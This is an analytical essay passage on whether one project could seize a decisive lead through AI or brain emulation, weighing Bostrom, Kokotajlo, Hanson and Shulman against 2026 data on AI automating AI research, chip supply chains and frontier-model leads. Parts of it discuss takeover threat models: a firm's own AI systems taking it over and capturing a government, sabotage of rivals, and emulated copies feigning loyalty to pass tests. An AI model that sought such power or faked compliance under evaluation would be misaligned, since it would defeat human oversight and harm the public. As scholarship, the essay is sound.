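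Bostrom also thought an AI project could keep its lead better than a human organisation can. People leak secrets and pursue their own interests, whereas the parts of an AI system could all serve the same goal. A rival that learned the leader's method would still need time to switch to it. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) objected that a leader also needs time to turn a breakthrough into power. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested a bomb until July 1945. Meanwhile, rivals only need to find a way to resist, which Wu thought usually takes less time than finding a way to dominate. This is plausible where deterrence works, as with nuclear missiles, but less convincing if the leader can sabotage a rival's computers before the rival knows the race has begun.

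Kokotajlo's case for a single winner in a slower takeoff depends on secrecy. He expected research to speed up ten to a hundred times, but leaks and spying to speed up very little because humans would still be doing them. He also didn't expect commercial pressure to force the leader to reveal its secrets. When he wrote in 2019, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was losing about a billion dollars a year, and the parent kept funding it. In his scenario, the leading AI companies become secretive early on, keep reading everyone else's research, and live on money from investors or governments.

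Leaks might still cut the leader's margin to six months. Kokotajlo likened that to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but his own multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year standard for world domination, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress ran at least sixty times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution.

When he withdrew part of the argument, he explained that he was imagining a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, not going to war with the United States. The company's technology would have made its lobbying and activism far more effective, and its own AI systems would probably have taken over the company first. It wouldn't have to make its own chips or electricity, since it could give orders to the people who do.

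### Machines in place of hired researchers

Nobody has built a nanofactory, but AI laboratories have begun to use their own AI for research they used to hire people to do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude did 26% of the work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

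The company compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check it, but tests on published research support the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems in 2024 that were given a published paper's code and data could reproduce its results about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later, they were scoring at the top of the test's range.

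A laboratory that replaces researchers with AI needs fewer people for a given amount of research, but it needs more chips and electricity, so it doesn't become independent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's spending on AI there, which rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, or $150,000 over 250 working days.

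Yudkowsky expected the improvements to feed on themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or computing power. Two feedback loops contribute. Better algorithms affect how easily people find still better ones, and they also make AI more capable, which lets it help more with the search. The strength of each loop is the product of the percentage effects along it. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, and growth slows down if they add up to less.

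Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms raise the rate of discovery by 0.4% directly. They also make the AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%, so this indirect effect adds another 0.4%. The total is 0.8%, and because that is less than 1%, progress slows unless someone adds more people or chips. If AI became twice as useful in research, the indirect effect would double to 0.8% and the total would be 1.2%, enough for progress to speed up without more people or chips.

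Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable AI models are, to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining itself. They calculated that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, with ample evidence that it has been rising. Shortages of human labour, experiments, data or computing power could weaken this feedback loop again, and AI might get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else.

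The gap between 9% and 15% is a small safety margin. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the economists called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a "reproduction number", which is much like Yudkowsky's *k*. A system can pass that threshold before anyone notices progress accelerating, and progress can also be fast below it.

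Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not make a laboratory self-sufficient, because the definition holds outside inputs fixed rather than at zero. A laboratory could meet it while buying the same amount of electricity every month, and would still stop if the power company cut it off.

The gains also don't have to stay in one place. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, because progress in each research sector speeds up the others and rising output pays for more research. Both feedback loops depend on the wider economy, so unless one group owned most of it, the explosion would be closer to the economy-wide growth Hanson expected than to the single-project takeoff Yudkowsky feared.

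### Running everything from one place

A group that took over its suppliers' work would also have to manage it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. For example, a shopkeeper knows what each regular customer buys, and a dispatcher knows which lorry is half empty. Much of this knowledge is out of date by the time anyone writes it down, and some of it is hard to put into words.

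Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens both halves of this case. It can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and it can process far more data than any person. They model a headquarters and several local managers, such as those running the cafés in a chain. In the model, the case for a manager owning her café's ovens is stronger when she cannot pass her knowledge on to headquarters. Ownership gives her more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still profit from them if her deal with headquarters fell through.

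The result can change once the knowledge can travel. In the model, λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of her uncoordinated productivity that she could achieve alone. If there are *N* similar managers and headquarters can keep track of *K* of their cafés, central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

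With ten cafés and α at 0.2, if headquarters can follow only two cafés, central ownership does better when coordination makes effort more than 6.2 times as productive. If headquarters can follow all ten, a factor above about 1.24 is enough. Central ownership may also do better below these thresholds.

Shops moved in this direction long before today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each branch when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that single-shop businesses fell from about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 to a third in 2007.

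But Walmart centralised decisions about what to order, and it still buys the goods from other companies. It could also collect data from tills in its own shops, whereas a foreign chip maker has no reason to hand its know-how to a customer who plans to replace it. AI may make such know-how easier to write down without making its owners more willing to share it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give other reasons why some decisions might remain local. People still do better than machines in rare situations with little data. A signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to decide some things for itself. Laws may also require a human doctor, judge or pilot. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves. If they are right, the limits Hayek described will do less and less to restrain a group that already owns the factories.

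### Chips, power and other people's factories

AI can supply research and planning directly, but it can't supply chips or electricity until somebody builds the plants, and at present the laboratories mostly depend on other firms for both. Better algorithms can replace some of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This kind of substitution raises the limit in the bottleneck calculation. But they point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing supplies of computing power, which may in future be limited by electricity, capital or slow economic growth. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has considered a future in which shortages of energy and chips slow progress, but thinks it unlikely because progress has not visibly flattened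 so far.

A large country already has power stations and factories, so it could become self-sufficient more easily than a company could. It might even outgrow the rest of the world without a war. Today's large economies don't grow faster just because they are large, partly because a country can't use its output to make more workers. If AI and robots were advanced enough to serve as workers, a country could use its output to make more of them, and its growth might then speed up as its economy got bigger.

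If two countries follow the same accelerating growth path and one produces 50% more than the other, the larger economy is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The larger economy is then 128 times the size of the smaller and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

This result depends on the two countries neither trading with nor copying each other. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could still trade among themselves and would be the larger economy. A country or alliance would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else by cutting them off. It would also take an immediate loss, because no country today makes advanced chips entirely on its own. A government might accept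 that loss if it expected growth to make up for it within months.

Copying is harder to prevent. Firms in the leading country would want to sell their AI services and machines abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign engineers could take the machines apart. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid many profitable sales. A partial ban may achieve little. The Chinese company DeepSeek worked under American export controls, yet in January 2025 its R1 model appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. But *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report on whether an early lead in AI compounds or erodes, distinguishes catching up in what models can do from catching up in wealth. By the time a follower's engineers had copied a machine, the leader might also have moved on to a much better one. This is most likely if the follower's own AI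 is too weak to help with the copying.

For a single company, physical capital is the main obstacle. The world's buildings, machines and other productive assets are worth roughly $400 trillion, or four years of world output. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of physical capital. If robots that build more robots and factories could double that capital every month, it would be worth $512 trillion at the end, more than the rest of the world's combined. Doubling once a year would still be extraordinarily fast, but the company would finish with about $1.7 trillion.

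## Brain emulation as a test case

A brain emulation is a program, so a company could copy its emulated engineers and double its workforce as fast as it found computers to run them on, whereas factories take months to build. Emulation is also a convenient test case for the dispute over whether one project could win alone. An emulated worker thinks like the person whose brain the team scanned, so nobody has to guess how clever a new kind of mind would be or what it would want. The remaining questions are mostly about firms, governments and secrets. Hanson called emulation the AI scenario he understood best.

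### Scans, cell models and computers

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared emulation to moving a program from one kind of computer to another. A programmer can do this without understanding the program if he knows the language it is written in. Researchers could likewise copy a brain without knowing how it thinks if they knew how each small part responds to its neighbours.

To emulate a brain, a team needs a scan of a particular brain, detailed enough to show each cell's type, location and connections. It needs a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. It also needs enough cheap computing to run all the cell models together. Hanson explains in *The Age of Em* that one could then connect the emulation to eyes, ears and a mouth and talk to it.

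After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tried to estimate in *Whole Brain Emulation* how far away each input was. The consensus at the workshop was that a scan would need to separate points 5 nanometres apart within a slice, with slices 50 nanometres thick. The computing needed to emulate a human brain depends on how much detail matters, which nobody knew. The dates below assume that computers keep getting cheaper at the rates of the time.

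| What the model tracks | Calculations per second, at normal human speed | Year when $1 million buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron as a simple unit that fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of every small piece of every neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Concentrations of about a hundred chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

Sandberg and Bostrom also looked at who pays for each kind of progress. An enormous market unrelated to brains drives improvements in computers, while research grants support most microscopy. A few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or inferring a cell's behavior from an image, have little use outside emulation. Few people work on these tasks, and Sandberg and Bostrom found them the hardest to forecast. So anybody with money can buy the computers, and if one team ends up knowing something the others don't, it will probably be about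 the brain.

### Which input comes last

If scanning and cell models were ready before computers were fast enough, teams would emulate small animals first. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a human brain, and a macaque brain has 14%. On Sandberg and Bostrom's trends, computers could run a mouse brain emulation 11 to 19 years before a human one, and a macaque brain emulation three to five years before. Everyone would expect human emulation before it arrived, and the first human emulations would probably run slower than a living brain.

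This case is more reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that many groups will develop emulations at about the same time. By the same calculation, spending $1 billion on a computer instead of $1 million brings the date forward by 11 to 19 years. A budget ten times larger therefore gains about four to six years, and one twice as large gains one or two. When computing comes last, rivals with similar budgets stay close, but a government that can outspend everybody else tenfold could have emulations to itself for years. Much the same is true if scanning volume causes the delay, since money buys more microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that in both cases politics and investment would largely control the pace.

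Suppose instead that the last missing piece is a good model of how neurons behave, or software that can interpret the scans. Computing power would already be cheap by the time it was found. Whoever found it could go quickly from emulating simple brains to emulating complex ones with a small project and fairly small computers, and society would have little time to prepare.

Sandberg and Bostrom were discussing the surprise to society, not one team's lead over another. A team could keep a long lead only if the missing piece were also hard to steal or rediscover. The rule for how a synapse changes with use might be short enough to email, so the team that found it could quickly lose its lead. A hundred such rules and the laboratory skill to measure them would be much harder to copy.

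Hanson anticipated some of this in 1994. He thought the first few people to upload would have a strong advantage if hardware was already cheap enough to run them very fast, or if making a new emulation from a brain cost far more than copying an old one. They would have more experience and lower costs than latecomers, and employers would already know how well they worked. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job. Hanson wanted to speed up the research because he thought political delays would make this concentration worse by giving computers more time to get cheaper. He was predicting that a few people would dominate the labor market, not that one project would, since copies of those people could work for competing firms.

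### Hanson's race

*Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008), a post in the debate with Yudkowsky, begins with how brain emulation would be funded. Society as a whole might gain from an attempt with a 1% chance of success even if it cost a trillion dollars, but Hanson thought nobody could raise that much because there are "just too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims around". In his scenario, dozens of groups try once a 1% chance costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes. Eventually one group makes an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative.

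Hanson found it hard to see how this group could be much more than a year ahead. He couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so the group's rivals would be using similar methods and wouldn't need to start again. News of a success would also attract enormous investment.

The first emulation would probably cost too much to be useful. The leader would try many ways of simplifying the program, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected large savings at first, then many small ones. When an emulated worker became much cheaper than a human in some profession, the revenue would tempt somebody to start selling, even at the risk of leaks. The seller would then need approval from regulators and good relations with suppliers and distributors, and its customers would have to reorganise their workplaces. This might take months or years, so different groups might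 be the first to emulate a brain, the first to sell emulations, and the first to make them really cheap.

The later part of this story is convincing for a firm that wants customers, but the beginning depends more on copying than it first appears. If fifty groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and if any does, a 77% chance that it is the only one. When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, rivals probably won't make the discovery at the same time, so they have to catch up by learning from the winner.

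Hanson thought the leader might earn many trillions of dollars more than its rivals, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But he could not see how anyone would get far enough ahead to take over unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

### A million loyal engineers

Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, thought emulation was itself a way to create a powerful cartel, a group of producers who act together instead of competing. In his scenario, the leading project scans a few capable people who know the field and share an ideology. Instead of hiring from thousands of experts with their own plans, it can then run millions of copies that all start with the same aims. The copies buy up computers in several countries, run themselves faster, make emulation cheaper still, and use the proceeds to lobby governments.

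In his national project scenario, the state scans only people of proven loyalty. It can test copies of them to destruction and examine their digital brains directly. If a copy's values start to drift, the state deletes it and restores a saved version.

Hanson answered that a profit-seeking firm would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people "are unlikely to be pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that changing human nature enough to prevent this would take time.

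Shulman has a fairly good reply to the point about factions. One emulation can study for years at high speed before the team copies it, so the team has only one student to watch for changes, and each copy can work for a short time before a fresh one replaces it. Twins quarrel after decades of separate experience, which these copies would never have. But whatever a deleted copy has learned is lost unless it wrote it down, and an emulation that knows about the loyalty tests may behave well just to pass them. If the original has a hidden grievance, so does every copy, and the project could lose its whole workforce at once.

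Hanson's 1994 paper *If Uploads Come First* was closer to Shulman's view than his later replies were. In it, Hanson wrote that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly, and that investors might copy whole teams who worked well together. A family might even decide centrally how many copies to make to keep its price up, making it a modest cartel. He also suspected that someone in a family of a million copies would try hard to be different from the rest. Nobody knows how loyal copies would be to each other, but a leader could try many teams and keep the ones that held together.

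### Who would want to sell

Hanson's argument about loyalty assumes that the project is run for profit. Shulman called this "a big if". He doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. Even a chief executive might prefer to copy close friends and relatives, since emulations that acted as a cartel would earn more. Hanson replied that firms and nations would adopt emulation for the same reason they adopt any cheaper method, and that it was "nothing like nukes, which are only good for war".

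A state takeover would remove much of what slows Hanson's leader down. A government doesn't need customers, so it could keep its emulations off the market. It could also rewrite the regulations that delay a private seller. A major government would probably at least try to take control of something that could multiply its number of scientists by a thousand. But it would have to notice in time, and a foreign firm that was six months behind would still be six months behind after the leader was nationalised.

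James Miller's post *Billion Dollar Bots* imagines the American and Chinese militaries in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that both go slowly, but each does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. Hanson objected that there need not be a race to win. Shulman preferred treaties backed by inspection.

Shulman also argued, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), that the leader could do research far more cheaply than its rivals, because it could run copies of its own engineers for less than it costs to hire people. Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100. If the leader keeps her for its own research, it gives up $100 an hour in rent, the same amount a rival pays for her.

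Hanson is right if emulated engineers are for sale. But in Shulman's scenario, the leader keeps the method secret for a while, and its rivals can't rent an emulated engineer at any price. The leader also couldn't find customers for a million engineers at $100 an hour, so those it couldn't rent out would cost it only $10 an hour. Miller noted that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it wanted, but money doesn't help much if nobody will sell it emulated engineers. Shulman's argument is stronger while the monopoly lasts, but Hanson is right about what happens afterwards.

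How long it lasts depends on leaks. Shulman noted that companies often keep technical secrets for months and armies for much longer, when their people support the aim. In his account, the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, and it kept its secrets better from the Nazis. Hanson claimed only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans leaked to chimpanzees.

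A team of loyal copies might well leak less than an ordinary laboratory, but a single theft would be far more serious. In 1994 Hanson warned that if pirates stole even one copy of a person, they might end up enslaving millions of copies. A rival that stole a copy of one trained engineer would have much of what the leader knew, and could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

### How much the copies could improve themselves

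Shulman added a small model of the research the engineers would do. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years spent so far on making emulations more efficient, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* rises as *s* grows.

Suppose a hypothetical project has 2,000 human researchers and has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of work. At that staffing, doubling the total would take five years. With enough hardware to run a million emulated researchers, it would take less than four days.

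The next doubling takes 20,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000. If the first one doubled the project's efficiency, the second takes just as long. If efficiency rose by only 50%, the second takes a third longer, and progress slows. Shulman thought that a tenfold increase in hardware beyond what steady growth requires would bring "an immediate explosion". In his own model, though, more hardware makes everything happen sooner by the same factor and can't make a slowing process accelerate. A project with plenty of computers would get a quick burst of improvements, but the burst would continue only if the remaining improvements were easy enough, and Hanson expected them to be very hard.

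A million copies would also do less than a million different researchers, because the copies would tend to have the same ideas. Hanson made this point in 1994 about jobs that depend on creativity.

Shulman imagined that a state would supply the computers by handing over a large share of the country's server farms. A private firm might get them by secretly selling music, games and books made by its emulations, or by approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who could provide computer time. This is the weakest part of his case, because the owners of the world's server farms would soon notice that one customer wanted most of them.

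### A lead of one day

An emulation's speed could make a very short lead valuable. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation experiences a little over a year in an hour and about 27 years in a day, so a team that starts one day before its rivals could finish most of a scientific career's worth of thinking before they begin. In one of his comments, Shulman described an emulation that studies for a hundred years in eight hours, which is about 110,000 times human speed.

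The example assumes a lot of spare hardware. Running one brain 10,000 times faster takes as much computing as running 10,000 brains at normal speed. Even with the simplest neurons in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, one researcher at that speed would need 10²² calculations a second, and a team of a hundred would need 10²⁴.

The computers also have to be close together. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that at normal speed, the machines simulating one brain can be 300 kilometres apart before signals between them arrive later than they would in a living brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, the limit is 30 metres.

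None of this applies if sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met. Miller guessed that the first emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. At that speed, a one-day lead gives it time for less than two and a half hours of human thought. The one-day lead is dangerous mainly if the last step is a discovery about the brain and the discoverer already has a huge number of fast computers.

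The lead also shrinks in relative terms. After two days the leader has done twice as much thinking as the follower, but after ten days only 11% more. To benefit, the leader has to use the first few days to do something that stops its rivals or multiplies its own abilities. Emulations can program at their own speed, but a chemical reaction, a delivery of chips or a vote in parliament takes as long as before, so the leader might get 27 years of thought but only one day of experiments.

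### Who is mapping brains now

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly towards emulation. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which announced their results, counts more than 45 expert contributors from institutions including MIT, Berkeley, Harvard, the Allen Institute, Fudan University and Google. Two well-known mapping efforts, FlyWire (the brain of a fruit fly) and MICrONS (a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex), were also collaborations between many institutions, so work on brain emulation currently looks like many projects rather than one.

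The field has made progress since 2008, but the Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, puts a human emulation a few decades away. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that good experimental data is scarcer than hardware or algorithms, and that nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. Emulating brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, might be possible this decade for a few hundred million dollars, but a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly.

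In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the likeliest obstacles to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. They were probably half right, but the roundworm *C. elegans* shows why computing may not be the main difficulty. Biologists published a map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that detailed electrical measurements were still missing because the neurons were so small, and in 2025 sceptics could still complain that nobody had made a convincing digital worm. The difficulty with the worm is finding out what its cells do, and a faster computer doesn't help with that.

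Large budgets haven't removed the difficulty either. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with a budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than its founders expected.

For larger brains, the biggest expense by far is paying people to check the software's tracing of each neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping all the connections in a mouse brain. Imaging the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Checking the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

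A team whose software needed no human checking could therefore make the map for between a twenty-fourth and a hundredth of what others would pay. That advantage could put one project well ahead, and it might come from outside neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom thought powerful AI could greatly speed up brain research, in which case a leading AI company might be the first to have such software. But that company might also lose interest in emulation, since it would have less reason to copy people if its machines could already do the work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo that relies mainly on the 2025 report, asks whether emulation could arrive early enough to affect the development of superintelligence.

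The current spread of work across institutions is weak evidence about how a race would look, because little money is at stake yet. Shulman assumed that a billion-dollar emulation project would employ thousands of people. That is several times as many as worked in the whole field in 2025, so one rich employer could hire most of today's specialists and still have to train the majority of its staff.

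## Who builds frontier AI in 2026 and what they need from each other

Several companies are racing to build the strongest AI, whereas nobody is racing to finish a brain emulation yet. Much of what the AI companies buy is public, as are many of their models' scores. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese developers that take turns making news. On current scores, the three American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each is a single project, with one management that decides what to train, but none makes everything it needs.

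### One model's suppliers

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it credited Microsoft's data centres and Nvidia's processors for the computing behind the model. Nvidia designs its processors but pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. TSMC prints the processors' finest features with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. TSMC then mounts the processors beside stacks of fast memory that come mostly from South Korea.

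The market shares below are 2025 estimates from the research firms TrendForce (chipmaking), Counterpoint (memory) and Synergy (cloud). The replacement times are rough inferences from past cases.

| Input | Main suppliers | Concentration | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | One seller of the most advanced type | Ten years or more |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | TSMC has about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue and makes nearly all leading AI chips | Three to five years for a plant, longer for the know-how |
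| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | Three makers, with SK Hynix at about 60% | One to two years to approve another maker's parts |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon | Nvidia has most of the market | Two to three years for a new design |
| Data centres and power | Many builders and utilities, but three main makers of large gas turbines | Low for buildings, high for turbines | Months for a building, years for a turbine |
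| Cloud contracts | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, then Oracle and others | The top three have about 60% | Months, if anyone has spare capacity |
| Training data | The public web, publishers, specialist firms | Low | Weeks to months |
| Capital | Large technology companies, investment funds, states | Moderate | Months in a boom, perhaps never in a slump |
| State permission | The governments along the chain | One per territory | None without moving |

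ASML delivered its first prototype extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, but factories only began mass-producing chips with the technology in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese state programme had a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the programme thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first working chips. TSMC took from 2021 to late 2024 to build a plant in Arizona and reach mass production there, even though it already knew how to make the chips. A company that also had to learn the process would need much longer.

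Data suppliers are among the easiest to replace. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data for many laboratories. OpenAI and Google, which did not want a rival's partner handling their data, moved work to other suppliers within weeks.

Money is concentrated in a few companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese developers have much less. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

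Unlike the other inputs, each permission is available from only one source. ASML needs Dutch licences to export its advanced machines, a data centre needs a grid connection and planning consent, and a Chinese company has to register a public chatbot with the regulator. The United States does not require a licence to train a model, though it restricts who may buy the chips.

The inputs that would take longest to replace are the furthest up the supply chain from the laboratories. OpenAI could change its cloud provider with little effect on TSMC, but a stoppage at TSMC would affect every large laboratory in the West. The effect would be gradual because processors last for years. If a laboratory that normally doubles its stock of processors every year stopped receiving deliveries, it would keep the ones it had and end the year with half of what it had planned. A chip supplier can therefore slow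 a laboratory down for years but can't stop its work immediately, as a power cut would.

### Stakes and purchase commitments

These companies also own parts of each other. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The same month, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in chip design, granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. The right takes effect in stages as OpenAI buys AMD's processors and AMD's share price rises.

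Anthropic's ties to its investors are, if anything, more complicated. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. Court papers from early 2025 showed that Google, which runs a competing laboratory, owned 14%, with no voting rights or board seat. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia processors. Even ASML owns part of a laboratory, having paid €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of Mistral, a French developer.

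Critics call these deals circular, since some of the money an investor puts in comes back as sales. The deals also change the parties' incentives. If OpenAI takes $100 of profit from Microsoft's own AI products, Microsoft loses $100 but its stake in OpenAI gains about $27. Hanson's 2008 list included cross-ownership for this reason. Firms linked by non-voting shares are still separate actors, though less hostile than the word "race" suggests.

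The purchase commitments may matter more than the shares. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annual revenue was running at roughly $20 billion. A company that owes its suppliers that much has to keep selling, or keep persuading investors that it will.

### How long anyone stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It recorded which released model scored highest on each day from March 2023 to June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. Seventeen models led after it, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of those seventeen, at 98 days.

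This count is of models, and the lead passes between companies much more slowly because one company's model often replaces another of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 days without a break. By the scores in the same table, an OpenAI model led from April 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

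Their margins were small, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that difference equals about a week of progress. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the index ranks models by their best estimates, so it counts a lead even when the difference is too small to show which model is better. On this evidence, OpenAI held a small lead for over a year, apart from those three weeks.

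Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. This estimate uses a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leading model if it beats that model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

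Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the best American ones closed, so the gap between the countries looks similar to the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, counting models within one point of each other as equal. The longest gap was 14 months, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and the shortest was four. When the data ended, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Later scores fit the same pattern. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, roughly matched GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out.

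### Why the reports disagree

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of building web pages. The model "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. In November Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that export controls and a crackdown on copying might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

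Some of the contradiction comes from the units. Seven months of progress on Epoch's index is about 8 points, which is only 5% of a score of 160, so the same lag can seem large in months but tiny as a percentage. Percentages also depend on where a scale puts its zero, which is arbitrary on most of these scales.

The gap between Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models also depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, focused on cyber tasks, where it found the gap narrowing through mid-2026. NDTV reported its estimate that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

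All these measures use models that outsiders can test. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one writer put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and slightly outscored a Claude model from February. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was running a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and that Moonshot probably released its own within weeks of finishing it. That alone would make the gap about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's average for the same reason. Outsiders can't check these corrections, nor can they tell whether one of the three American companies is several months ahead of the others with a model it hasn't shown.

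### What the followers take from the leaders

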